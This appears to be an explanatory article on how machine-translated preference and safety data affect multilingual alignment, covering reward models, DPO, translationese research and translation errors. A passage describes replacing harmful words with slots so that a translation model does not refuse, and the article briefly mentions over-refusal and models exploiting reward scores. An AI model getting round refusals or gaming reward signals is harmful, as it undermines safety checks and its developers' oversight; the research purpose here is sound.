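# Risks of machine-translated preference and safety data in multilingual alignment

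## How preference and safety data reach other languages

Multilingual alignment means getting a language model to behave as its developers intend in every language its users write in. After a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, developers post-train it to follow instructions, give the kind of answer people prefer and refuse some requests. Most of the examples and judgments used in post-training are in English. A developer who wants to serve speakers of Hindi or Yoruba can collect new judgments from those speakers or machine-translate the existing data. Translation is cheaper and quicker, and developers use it widely, sometimes for whole examples and sometimes only for the prompts.

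### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

OpenAI's researchers described the standard pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by hired labelers (supervised fine-tuning), then collected the labelers' rankings of several model outputs and trained the model further on those rankings. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

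A ranking breaks down into preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any response a score, r(x, y). The labels contain no scores, only an order, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

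Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point for the chosen response gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, a flaw that lowers both equally doesn't change it. If a flaw appears mostly in rejected responses, however, the reward model can learn to treat it as a sign of a bad answer.

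Developers can use the scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because optimizing too strongly for the score produces answers that score well without being good. Best-of-n samples n answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

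Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. It computes the score from the language model's own probabilities, as r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training, and β is a constant. DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, so any errors in their text or labels affect the model directly.

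### Safety data and refusal training

Safety data consist of harmful and harmless prompts paired with the desired responses or labels. In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on refusals of harmful prompts, or build preference pairs in which the refusal is the chosen response. The data must also include harmless prompts, or the model will start refusing those too, which is called over-refusal. The most useful harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), for example, pairs a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that the models do not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. The Qwen3Guard models are guard models, separate classifiers that label prompts and responses before or after the main model handles them.

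A safety label depends on what the prompt means, so a mistranslation can make a correct label wrong. The original labels and responses also have faults, which translation copies into every target language. While preparing the open model of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative found refusals of benign prompts and some harmful answers in an existing safety dataset, and had another model rewrite the responses.

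### An English-centred supply

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. All came from computational linguistics conferences and workshops and had "safe" or "safety" in the abstract; Yong and colleagues discarded 28% as irrelevant. English-only papers outnumbered all others by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024 (118 against 35). English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. Newer work may have narrowed the gap since 2024. But Yong and colleagues chose these venues because they expected more linguistic diversity there than at machine-learning conferences, so the wider field was probably no more diverse.

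The same study also covered leading models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Of 24 models with a system report, 20 had wide multilingual support. Only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers).

Preference data are harder to obtain than fine-tuning examples. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, point out that developers can assemble fine-tuning examples from existing datasets or from a model, whereas preference data in principle require human judgment. Ideally, people would also provide new judgments from time to time, because the model learns to exploit the old ones. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, called high-quality preference data "virtually non-existent in many languages". Researchers who do create such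 data may not share it. According to *CAPO* (2025), the teams behind four earlier efforts to build multilingual preference data had released none of it.

Safety data are also difficult to produce in other languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, note that recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and costly, and that human red-teaming rarely covers low-resource languages at scale. A well-aligned model asked to translate a harmful prompt will often refuse, and even when machine translation succeeds, it adds no local context.

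Besides its advantages in cost and coverage, translation produces parallel data, with the same prompt in every language, which makes comparison possible. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges, people translated 20 English instructions by hand into six languages, including Urdu and Yoruba, and annotators then chose which model responses they preferred in each language. If speakers had written separate prompts for each language, a judge's lower score in Yoruba might have come from harder prompts.

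### Routes into another language

The main routes differ in how much text passes through a translator and in where the judgment comes from.

| Route | Translated parts | Source of the responses | Source of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the whole pair | Prompt and both responses | The English dataset | The English label, carried over |
| Translate only the prompt | Prompt | A model writing in the target language | A reward model, an AI judge or people, after the responses exist |
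| Generate everything in the language | None | A model | Usually an AI judge or reward model, sometimes with written principles |
| Adapt culturally | Prompt, with local people, places or laws in place of the English ones | A model or a human writer | The original label, after a check by AI judges or people |
| Collect from native speakers | None, or only shared prompts | Speakers or models | Native speakers |

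Wu and colleagues tried the first route as a baseline. They ran the training data of summarization reward models through Google Translate, trained new reward models on the result, and used these to pick the best of several summaries. Their own method used no translated preference data and instead applied a reward model from one language unchanged in another. Across 30 language pairs, a large language model preferred the summaries picked by the transferred reward models to those of the unaligned model in 58.8% of comparisons, versus 57.5% for the reward models trained on translated data. The gap is small, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translation quality confounds the comparison. Still, the result makes reusing the English reward model unchanged a relevant baseline for translated preference data.

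Many projects combine routes. Dang and colleagues translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages with NLLB, an open translation model. For each prompt, one Cohere model answered in English and its answer was translated, while a more multilingual Cohere model answered directly in the target language. A reward model then labelled each pair of answers, ranking the translated one lower 91% of the time. This fit the researchers' aim of steering the model away from translationese (the features that mark a text as translated). However, the 91% figure can't be attributed to translation alone, because the translated answers also came from a different and less multilingual model.

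In *CAPO*, the rejected response is a raw machine translation and the chosen one is the same translation corrected by a human editor, with 100 training pairs for each direction of translation. *The Art of Asking* (2025) uses a model to rewrite translated prompts to make them more natural and more demanding, as a substitute for native prompts, which are "notoriously hard to get".

Neuwinger and colleagues adapt harmful prompts to other cultures with a method that avoids refusals by the translation model. A model replaces the harmful words in an English prompt with typed slots, such as one for an illicit substance, and translates the resulting template, which no longer contains those words. It then fills the slots in the target language, in some versions with local groups or events. Filling the same slots with harmless words produces a benign version of the prompt. Other models check the results.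 Native or fluent speakers of 11 languages reviewed a sample and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, so the benign prompts need more human checking.

Human annotators can also produce preference data in many languages, but on a smaller scale. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) gathered 6,423 human-annotated preference pairs across 47 language varieties, or about 137 per variety.

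### Okapi

The best-known early case is Okapi, which Lai et al. (2023) presented as the first system to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to open models in multiple languages. They started with the 52,000 English instructions in the Alpaca dataset and generated another 106,000 with a model. ChatGPT then translated all 158,000, with their inputs and answers, into 26 languages from Russian to Kannada. Bactrian-X had translated only the instructions and inputs and let ChatGPT answer in the target language. Lai et al. instead limited the multilingual work to translation because they expected ChatGPT's hallucinations, biases and reasoning errors to be worse outside English.

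The responses in Okapi's preference data were written by models in each target language, although Dang and colleagues describe the data as translated from English. For each language, Lai and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the translated Alpaca instructions, then had it write several responses in that language to each of 42,000 further translated instructions. ChatGPT translated each instruction and its responses into English and ranked the English versions for correctness, coherence and naturalness, with no ties allowed. Lai and colleagues applied these rankings to the original responses and trained a reward model for the language on the ranked responses. They used the remaining 64,000 instructions as prompts for reinforcement learning.

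So a model wrote the text in Telugu, but the judgment was based on an English translation. This is a reasonable way to judge correctness if the translation is faithful, but a strange way to judge naturalness, because a translator that turns clumsy Telugu into smooth English hides the fault that the ranking is supposed to penalize.

The measured gains were modest. On a translated set of grade-school science questions, the BLOOM model averaged 28.2% before any tuning, 28.4% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 30.0% after reinforcement learning. In the seven low-resource languages, accuracy after reinforcement learning was 25.6%, roughly what guessing among four options would give. ChatGPT had translated these tests as well, and multiple-choice accuracy is weak evidence of whether speakers would like the answers. Lai and colleagues warned of noise in the data and of a possible mismatch with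 what people would write. Researchers still use the data. The experiments in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) draw on Okapi's comparisons, with 12,000 samples per language for DPO and 16,000 for reward models.

### What developers report

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states an unusually explicit policy. Meta tried to avoid fine-tuning on machine-translated data because of translationese and possible biases around names, gender and culture, and because it did not want the model to see only tasks rooted in an English-speaking context. It made one exception, for synthetic quantitative reasoning problems. Their language was simple enough that translation caused few or no quality issues, and adding them brought strong gains on a multilingual mathematics test.

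This exception, translated reasoning data, made up 34.6% of the multilingual fine-tuning mix, while human annotations made up 2.4%. Older language-processing datasets supplied 44.2%, and the other 18.8% came from human-written prompts with model answers that the developers had filtered using a reward model. The multilingual mix was a small part of all the post-training data. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) puts English at 97% of Llama 3.1's post-training data, or 82% without code, and adds that little is known about the data mixes of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen3.

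The Qwen Team used its own system, Qwen-MT, to translate Qwen3Guard's safety training data into 15 additional languages, citing the scarcity of multilingual safety datasets. It checked the translations for mixed languages, ran an AI judge over them and had people review random samples. Chinese and English still account for nearly half of the 1.19 million training samples. The guard models support 119 languages and dialects, so performance in most of them must depend heavily on transfer from the others.

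Researchers outside the large companies reuse translated sets in much the same way. *CroCo* (2026) uses Dolci, an open post-training dataset, translated into six languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes its training prompts from XSafety, a benchmark of 2,800 safety queries in each of ten languages. Professionals proofread XSafety's machine translations twice, with a reported pass rate above 99% on a 10% sample. Most translated training data are checked far less carefully.

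The Apertus developers combined several routes. They kept the prompts of Dolci's preference set, which include some multilingual chat, and discarded its responses and labels. They had 24 models write new responses and an AI judge score each one for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The best-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one and the worst-scoring became the rejected one, which produced 245,898 pairs. They also used an online form of DPO, in which the model being trained writes the responses and a judge scores them batch by batch, again without human rankings.

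The Apertus 1.5 developers also translated 50,000 reasoning tasks into 12 languages for reinforcement learning, much the same kind of material for which Meta had made its exception. When they searched their training data for leaked test questions, they found that the real leaks clustered in multilingual datasets containing translated benchmark items. The final stage trains the smaller of the two released models to follow a written charter. All 8,354 safety prompts in that stage come from an English dataset, so anything it teaches about refusing in other languages has to carry over from English.

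## How translated text differs from text written in the language

Every sentence of a translation can be accurate and grammatical while the text as a whole still differs from what speakers of the language write. Spanish verb endings show who the subject is, so speakers usually write "creo que" ("I think that") and add the pronoun "yo" ("I") for emphasis or contrast. A translator who keeps seeing "I think that" in the English may write "yo creo que" more often than someone writing originally in Spanish would. Each instance is correct Spanish, so the excess shows up only when the phrases are counted over many pages.

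Translationese consists of shifts like this one. *Translationese*, a tutorial by Wintner (2016), describes it as a statistical phenomenon and not a sign of poor translation. Mistranslation, which changes what a text means, is a separate problem, so a dataset will still contain translationese after every mistranslation has been removed.

### Interference and the proposed universals

Martin Gellerstam named the phenomenon "translationese" in a 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. Gideon Toury (1980, 1995) proposed two laws of translation. Under the law of interference, features of the source text carry over into the translation. Under the law of growing standardization, translators adapt the text to the existing norms of the target language and culture. Interference makes a translation look foreign, while standardization can make it more conventional than text originally written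 in the language. In 1993 Mona Baker proposed that some features are typical of translated text whatever the source language. These "translation universals" exclude interference by definition, and the usual candidates are simplification, explicitation and normalization.

| Feature | What happens | Example, from English into Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Patterns of the source language carry over | "I think that" becomes "yo creo que", with a pronoun that speakers often leave out |
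| Simplification | Vocabulary or structure becomes plainer | "She trudged home" becomes "caminó a casa" ("she walked home") |
| Explicitation | The translation spells out what the source implies | "It was raining. We stayed in." becomes "Llovía, así que nos quedamos en casa" ("It was raining, so we stayed at home") |
| Normalization | Unusual or informal wording becomes standard | "Gonna rain, I reckon" becomes "Creo que va a llover" ("I think it is going to rain") |

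According to research cited in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026), the strength and form of translationese depend on the language pair, the type of text, the translator's expertise and whether the translation is written or spoken. A figure for parliamentary speeches may therefore not apply to chatbot answers.

### Telling translated text from original text

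If translations differ from originals in how often they use certain words, a program that counts words should be able to tell them apart. Baroni and Bernardini (2006), in *A new approach to the study of translationese*, trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, to distinguish translated from original Italian articles about geopolitics. A combination of these classifiers was right 86.7% of the time, well above the average of ten people who tried the same task, five of them professional translators. The useful cues included personal pronouns, adverbs and function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "also").

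In *Translationese and Its Dialects*, Koppel and Ordan (2011) trained classifiers to identify translated text and its source language using only the frequencies of 300 function words, so that the classifiers could not rely on topic. The texts were European Parliament speeches, some originally in English and some translated into English from Finnish, French, German, Italian or Spanish, split into chunks of roughly 2,000 words. One classifier distinguished translated chunks from original ones with 96.7% accuracy, and another identified which of the five languages a translation came from with 92.7% accuracy.

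The word "the" was about 12% more frequent in the translations than in the originals. "Therefore" was nearly twice as frequent, and "he" less than half as frequent. Explicitation could account for all three, if translators add connecting words and replace pronouns with nouns ("the man" for "he"). But the categories can be hard to tell apart in data. Koppel and Ordan note that simplification might also explain why pronouns are rarer.

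Other markers depend on the source language. "Me" made up 0.15% of the words in original English, 0.03% in translations from Finnish and 0.20% in translations from German, so a low rate can suggest translation from one language and a high rate translation from another. A classifier trained on translations from one Romance language and tested on another was right 84.5% to 91.5% of the time, but when Finnish was one of the two languages, most results were near 60%. Accuracy fell similarly when both the genre and the source languages changed. The classifier trained on parliamentary speeches reached only 64.8% on newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean. Training on both collections brought accuracy back to 90.5%, so some features recur across very different languages and genres. Still, a detector is reliable only on text like its training data, and most chatbot answers are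 much shorter than 2,000 words.

Volansky, Ordan and Wintner (2015), in *On the features of translationese*, built separate classifiers for different sets of features to find out which ones distinguish translations. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, list the accuracies they obtained:

| Feature | Accuracy |
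|---|---|
| Mean sentence length | 65% |
| Mean word length | 66% |
| Type-token ratio (distinct words divided by all words) | 72% |
| Individual pronouns | 77% |
| Punctuation | 81% |
| Function words | 96% |
| Parts of speech: single, in pairs, in threes | 90%, 97%, 98% |
| Three-item sequences with at least two function words | 100% |

Apart from pronouns and punctuation, the features at the top measure simplification, and on their own they are poor at telling translations from originals. Part-of-speech sequences, which capture interference, work far better. This suggests that richer vocabulary alone would not make a translation pass for an original, because most of the evidence is in the grammar.

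### What machine translation adds

A machine translation system learns which renderings are likely. If human translators render a word one way 70% of the time and another way 30%, a system that always picks the more likely option will never use the second. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, looked for this loss of variety in one older, phrase-based statistical type of system and two neural types. They trained each on about 1.5 million sentence pairs per language pair from the European Parliament, then had it translate the source sentences it was trained on, which was the most favourable test possible.

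In the human French text, words outside the 2,000 most frequent made up 13.6% of the total, compared with 10.9% to 11.8% in the machine translations. The translations also used a less diverse mix of inflected forms for each word. All three systems, now obsolete, showed these losses in both language pairs (English with French and with Spanish). Correction by a human editor is an incomplete remedy, at least for systems of that period. Vanmassenhove and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which corrected machine translations were simpler than human translations and showed more interference from the source language.

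Large language models should produce more natural translations, since they are trained on huge amounts of text by native speakers before they are trained to translate. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English, including news articles and forum comments. Three expert translators marked the passages that followed the source's phrasing or sentence structure too closely. One example is "gain more quality of life", a word-for-word translation from German of what an English speaker would call "improve the quality of life". Li and colleagues classed a document as significantly affected if such passages made up more than 20% of its length. This measure is narrower than the statistical definition because it includes only what an expert notices, and it counts those passages as errors.

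When GPT-4 translated into Chinese, 43% of the documents were significantly affected, compared with 50% into English. The averages over all combinations of model and prompt were 45.0% and 51.1%. Asking GPT-4 for a natural style lowered its rate to 35% into Chinese but raised it to 53% into English. When GPT-4 translated first and then polished its own translation, the rates fell to 25% and 42%, so it could evidently write more naturally than it did when only asked to translate.

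Li and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning on examples of translation. Their experts checked a sample of widely used training examples and found that 40.4% of the English-Chinese ones and 34.2% of the German-English ones exceeded the same 20% threshold. The team then had GPT-4 polish the translations in such a training set and fine-tuned smaller models on the result. The experts ranked the output of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with 1 as the best rank. Polishing the training data improved the average rank from 2.3 to 1.4 for translation into Chinese and from 2.3 to 1.7 for translation into English. Training on new, unpolished GPT-4 translations improved it only to 2.2 and 2.0, so most of the gain came from the polishing. Discarding the least natural 20% of the training examples also helped, but discarding too many made the translations worse.

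GPT-4 is several generations behind current models, and Li and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so rates may well be lower now. Polishing is still an easy step to add when translating alignment data. It would need care with preference pairs, because polishing both responses could remove a fault in style that made one of them worse.

### Translationese in text that models write directly

Valentini and colleagues tested whether translating only the prompt and letting a model answer in the target language keeps translationese out of the responses. They trained a separate classifier for each of German, Spanish, Greek, Pashto and English, using only human writing, half of it original and half translated by people. The Pashto texts were original and translated Wikipedia articles. The others were European Parliament speeches, in pieces of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On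 human texts held back for testing, accuracy was 87.5% in Pashto and above 99% in the other four languages.

The team then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B the first sentence of a speech and asked them to continue it in the target language. The classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, the shares were 56.6% and 34.7%. When the same models translated human speeches from English, the classifier labelled 100% of the German translations and at least 95% of the Spanish ones as translated. Writing directly in the target language therefore greatly reduces translationese but does not eliminate it.

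The English texts serve as a control, because a classifier trained on human speeches might react to machine-written style rather than to signs of translation. The English classifier did label some of the models' English as translated. In a second experiment, on a corpus restricted to confirmed native speakers, it labelled almost none as translated, while the models' German still scored 18% to 26% higher than their English. However, one peculiarity of a model can shift the score. Llama's Spanish texts scored lower when Google Translate translated them from Llama's English than when Llama wrote them directly in Spanish. The likely reason is that the Llama texts used the article "el" ("the") less than half as often as the human and Gemini texts, and the classifier treats frequent "el" as a sign of translation.

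More surprisingly, the models' Greek and Pashto texts looked less translated than their German and Spanish texts, although the models had far less Greek and Pashto to learn from. Valentini and colleagues suggest that training data in smaller languages may contain less translated text, or that German and Spanish are close enough to English for the models to carry over English patterns. Flawed data may partly explain the Pashto result, because some of the supposedly original Wikipedia articles may be translations.

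The German texts differed from native writing mainly in common words. "Äußerst" ("extremely") is a strong sign of translation, and the models mostly avoided overusing it. "Auch" ("also") is the strongest sign of original German, but the models' use of it resembled that in translated text. People tend to miss this kind of difference. A native speaker on the research team judged single German sentences and marked none of Gemini's as translated but 37.5% of Llama's. The check used only 60 sentences per language, and one sentence contains much less evidence than 2,000 tokens. Valentini and colleagues think that training on human preferences may have removed the oddities that readers notice. If so, human judgments are least able to correct the oddities that remain.

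The study doesn't establish the cause. The models may process other languages partly through English internally, or they may be imitating translated text in their training data.

### What models learn from translated text

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, isolated the effect of translated training data. The experiments use English as the target language, the reverse of the usual direction, because English has good tests and plenty of native text for comparison. The training data was web text in 24 languages, from Swedish to Zulu, that Gemma 3 27B had translated into English. For each source language, Kunz trained small models of 125 million parameters on 100 megabytes of the translations and, where there was enough text, on a gigabyte. Kunz also trained models on the same amounts of native English.

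One measure was perplexity on native English text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The other was accuracy on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains a grammatical error. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence.

| Training text | Perplexity on native web text | Accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB native English | 29.06 | 67.1% |
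| 100 MB translated, range over 24 languages | 38.22–79.37 | 63.3–67.7% |
| 1 GB native English | 15.25 | 75.4% |
| 1 GB translated, range over 19 languages | 20.96–25.95 | 69.0–74.4% |

No model trained on translated text matched the native English model in perplexity at either corpus size. Part of the gap on web text arises because the native models were trained on text from the same collection as the test. On three other kinds of text, from Wikimedia sites, the best models trained on one gigabyte of translated text came within 1.3 to 1.6 points of the native model. On grammar, a few models trained on the smaller translated corpora did as well as the native model, but at one gigabyte every model trained on translated text did worse.

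The source language influenced what the models learned. With one gigabyte of training text, grammar scores were higher when the source language was closer to English in syntax (a correlation of 0.61). Swedish scored highest, although Tamil, which is very different from English, was also among the best. Translation quality strongly predicted perplexity (correlations of about −0.8 or stronger) but had no clear relation to grammar scores. A better translator may therefore produce more generally useful text without correcting the grammatical preferences that a model learns from it. Models trained on translations from similar languages also predicted each other's training text somewhat better than other pairs did. The traces of the source language that Koppel and Ordan found in human translations therefore remain after both machine translation and training.

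The corpora also differed in topics, noise and variety, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of grammar. Kunz expects the drawbacks to be greater when translating from English into smaller languages, the direction most developers need, because machine translation is weaker there. It is unknown whether much larger models are more or less sensitive.

### When the training data and the test share the same artifacts

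Kunz could measure the harm because the tests were originally written in English. In most other languages, the available tests are themselves translations, which can hide the harm or even make it look like a benefit.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) demonstrated this in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* using natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The main multilingual test, XNLI, consists of English sentence pairs and their professional translations into 14 other languages. Artetxe and colleagues trained a multilingual model on the original English training data, on machine translations of it into Spanish or Finnish, and on English back-translated through one of those languages.

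All the translated versions seemed to help. Average accuracy on XNLI was 81.0% after training on the original English and about 83% after training on any of them. The researchers then asked native speakers to build a comparable Spanish test. The speakers started from Spanish web pages and wrote the hypotheses themselves, and professionals then translated the test into English.

| Training data | Spanish test translated from English | Test written in Spanish | The same test, translated into English |
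|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 85.5% | 81.0% | 77.5% |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 87.5% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 87.1% | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| English back-translated through Spanish | 87.1% | 81.4% | 78.6% |

Training on translated Spanish raised accuracy by two points on the translated Spanish test and by 0.3 points on the test written by Spanish speakers. Translated Finnish worked almost as well as translated Spanish, even though the test was in Spanish. So most of the gain came from training on translated text, whatever its language.

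People and machines translate the premise and hypothesis of each pair separately, so a word that appears in both, such as "big", may be translated in two different ways. Models trained on original English tend to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence implies the other. This shortcut works less well on a translated test, where fewer words match, and training on translated pairs weakens it. On an English test designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, an English-only model improved from 64.9% to 80.6% after training on data back-translated through Finnish. The same model dropped from 72.9% to 56.6% on antonyms and also got worse at reasoning about numbers. An average score on a translated test showed the improvement but not these losses.

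Preference pairs can have the same problem, because a pipeline that translates the prompt and the two responses separately can make their shared wording inconsistent. If the test pairs go through the same translator, they will have the same inconsistencies, and a model adapted to them will score well. Okapi took this risk by using ChatGPT to translate both its training and test data. To find out whether translated training data harmed the model, a developer needs a test that speakers wrote in their own language.

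### The case for using translated data anyway

Many languages have very little text other than translations, and the evidence that translated text helps in that situation is fairly good. Kunz cites a 2024 study by Doshi and colleagues in which adding pretraining text translated from English improved models for Indian languages. But in the same study, models trained on text translated into English became worse at judging whether English sentences were acceptable. Kunz also cites work from 2025 that found benefits from translated pretraining text in languages with fewer resources.

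Kunz's own results support this position more strongly than the equal-size comparison suggests. A developer who can find only 100 megabytes of native text may be able to translate a gigabyte. All 19 models trained on a gigabyte of translations outperformed the model trained on 100 megabytes of native English, both in perplexity on native text and on the grammar test, so the extra text more than made up for the translationese. The weakest of the 19 reached a perplexity of 25.95 on web text, compared with 29.06 for the model trained on native English. The advantage would probably be smaller for a language that machines translate badly.

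Translated documents keep the subject matter of their sources, so a model trained on them may know little about the people, places and customs its users write about, however many documents it sees. Volume is also a weaker reason to use translated data for preference training than for pretraining. A translated web page gives a model more examples of the language, whereas a translated preference pair repeats a judgment someone has already made about an English text.

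## How translation errors change meaning, and what checking catches

Translated data keep the labels given to the English text, so mistranslations like those described below can make a correct label wrong. Many other errors leave the label correct, because a clumsy phrase rarely changes which answer is more accurate or whether a request is dangerous.

### Errors that matter for alignment data

| Error | Harmless example | What it damages |
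|---|---|---|
| Wrong word sense | "How do I kill a frozen program?", with a verb that applies only to living things | The prompt, which may now look violent although its label calls it harmless |
| Lost negation or condition | "Suggest desserts without nuts" becomes "Suggest desserts with nuts" | The prompt, and through it the label, because the better English answer is now the worse one |
| Changed number or name | "1.4 billion people" becomes "1,4 billones de personas", which means 1.4 trillion in Spanish | The response, which is now false but may still carry the "chosen" label |
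| Shifted politeness | One German response addresses the user as "du" and the other as "Sie" | The responses, which now differ in a way the English annotator never saw |
| Added toxicity | "You silly goose" becomes "You idiot" | The response, which turns from friendly to insulting |
| Removed toxicity | "That arrogant clown of a referee" becomes "That referee" | The prompt or response, which no longer fits a label such as "rude" |
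| Softening by the translator | "Write a brutal review of my novel" becomes "Write an honest review of my novel" | The prompt, which is now milder than the one people labelled |
| Refusal by the translator | An apology appears where the translation should be | The prompt, which has disappeared |

A lost negation in the prompt is the most direct way for translation to reverse a preference. For example, if the original prompt asks for a dessert without nuts and the translation asks for one with nuts, the annotator's chosen response no longer fits the request. An error in only one response can make the better response worse than the other, even though the prompt is unchanged. If the same error occurs in both responses, much of its effect cancels out.

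Politeness is a borderline case, since "du" and "Sie" are both correct German for "you". But if a translator handles the two responses in a preference pair separately and uses "du" in one and "Sie" in the other, a German reader might prefer one response for its form of address alone.

Translation can accidentally change toxicity, because insults in two languages rarely have exactly the same strength. The translation model's safety training can also cause it to soften harmful text or refuse to translate it. A pipeline that silently drops the refused items loses harmful prompts in particular, and probably the most harmful ones.

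*Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) documents several errors in two widely used Ukrainian translations of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. One translation is by the Okapi team and the other is called Global-MMLU. In one error, a species' "relatively long lifespan" became a long "life cycle", which refers to its stages of development. In another, an "aquatic organism" became a "watery" one. The answer option "Only I", where "I" is a Roman numeral, became "Тільки я" ("only me"). The answer key still marks the same option as correct or incorrect, but the option no longer makes sense. Safety data contain similar mistakes, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car" in the MultiJail benchmark.

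### When grammar gives away the answer

English often leaves out information that another language requires, so the translator has to supply it. Winogrande, a test of everyday reasoning, asks which of two nouns fits a blank. In one item, people worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket, but one escapes damage. Ukrainian past-tense verbs agree with the gender of their subject, and "bed" is neuter while "blanket" is feminine. The version in MuBench, a collection of tests translated into 61 languages, has a neuter verb after the blank, so a model can choose "bed" from the grammar alone. In other items, the verb ending may match the wrong noun. Yukhymenko and colleagues repaired the example by writing out every possible verb ending in brackets.

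Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated Winogrande into eight languages of eastern and southern Europe and tested small and mid-sized models on the result. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher than on existing translations, which the team counts as evidence of better quality. That inference is weak because a better translation can raise scores by removing a misleading word ending or lower them by removing a clue that gives away the answer. In Ukrainian, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49.5%, no better than guessing, to 54.9%, while Gemma 3 12B fell from 61.9% to 58.0%. In Bulgarian, all four models scored higher on an older version made with professional translators than on the new automatic one. The team concludes that some combinations of language and test still need human work.

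Translation can add the same kind of clue to preference pairs. Suppose a user writes "I'm tired", which a translator renders as "Estoy cansado", the masculine form. If the translator handles the two responses separately, one may address the user as "cansado" and the other as "cansada", the feminine form. A reader would notice the mismatch, and a reward model could learn from it, even though neither English response had this error.

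Yukhymenko and colleagues recommend translating a question and its answer options in a single request, so that the translator sees the grammar they share. The same approach would suit a prompt and its two responses, though a model that sees both responses might make their wording more alike and blur the difference that the annotator judged.

### How often current systems make errors

The most thorough public measurements come from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings of translations for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, bilingual annotators marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Passages translated from English averaged roughly 95 to 180 words, depending on the type of text.

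The table shows translations from English and groups languages roughly by how much digital text they have. Claude 4 is an example of a strong general-purpose model that was not the best translator. The error counts are averages over all human-rated translations in each language, including weak ones.

| Resources | Target language | Best system | Claude 4 | Human translation | Minor and major errors per passage |
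|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Chinese | 88.4 | 86.9 | 82.1 | 1.6 and 0.4 |
| High | Japanese | 85.8 | 79.3 | 89.2 | 1.0 and 0.2 |
| High | Russian | 83.4 | 75.9 | 70.5 | 1.8 and 0.9 |
| Middle | Ukrainian | 90.3 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 0.8 and 0.3 |
| Middle | Estonian | 78.8 | 53.0 | 83.1 | 2.7 and 1.1 |
| Middle | Icelandic | 77.6 | 47.8 | 87.5 | 3.2 and 1.7 |
| Low | Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 83.2 | 92.6 | 1.7 and 2.0 |
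| Low | Maasai | 9.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 0.2 and 1.2 |

It is safer to compare scores within a language than directly across languages, because the annotators and the sets of systems differed between languages. The choice of translator matters much more in some languages than in others. Claude 4 was 1.5 points behind the best system in Chinese but almost 30 points behind in Icelandic. NLLB, the open model Dang and colleagues used to translate their preference prompts, scored 24.1 in Icelandic and 75.6 in Bhojpuri.

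Bhojpuri, which is closely related to Hindi, shows that a language with little digital text need not have poor translations. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations largely unusable, and systems often produced Swahili instead. But the low scores may partly reflect unreliable ratings, because the human translation scored just as badly and the Maasai annotators agreed with one another only weakly (a correlation of 0.17).

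These figures probably overstate the errors in a typical alignment dataset. The organizers deliberately chose difficult news, speech and social media texts, and the systems date from 2025, so newer models should do better, at least in well-supported languages. But the scores measure general quality, so a translation missing one "not" could score well and still reverse a label, while awkward phrasing could lower the score without making any label wrong.

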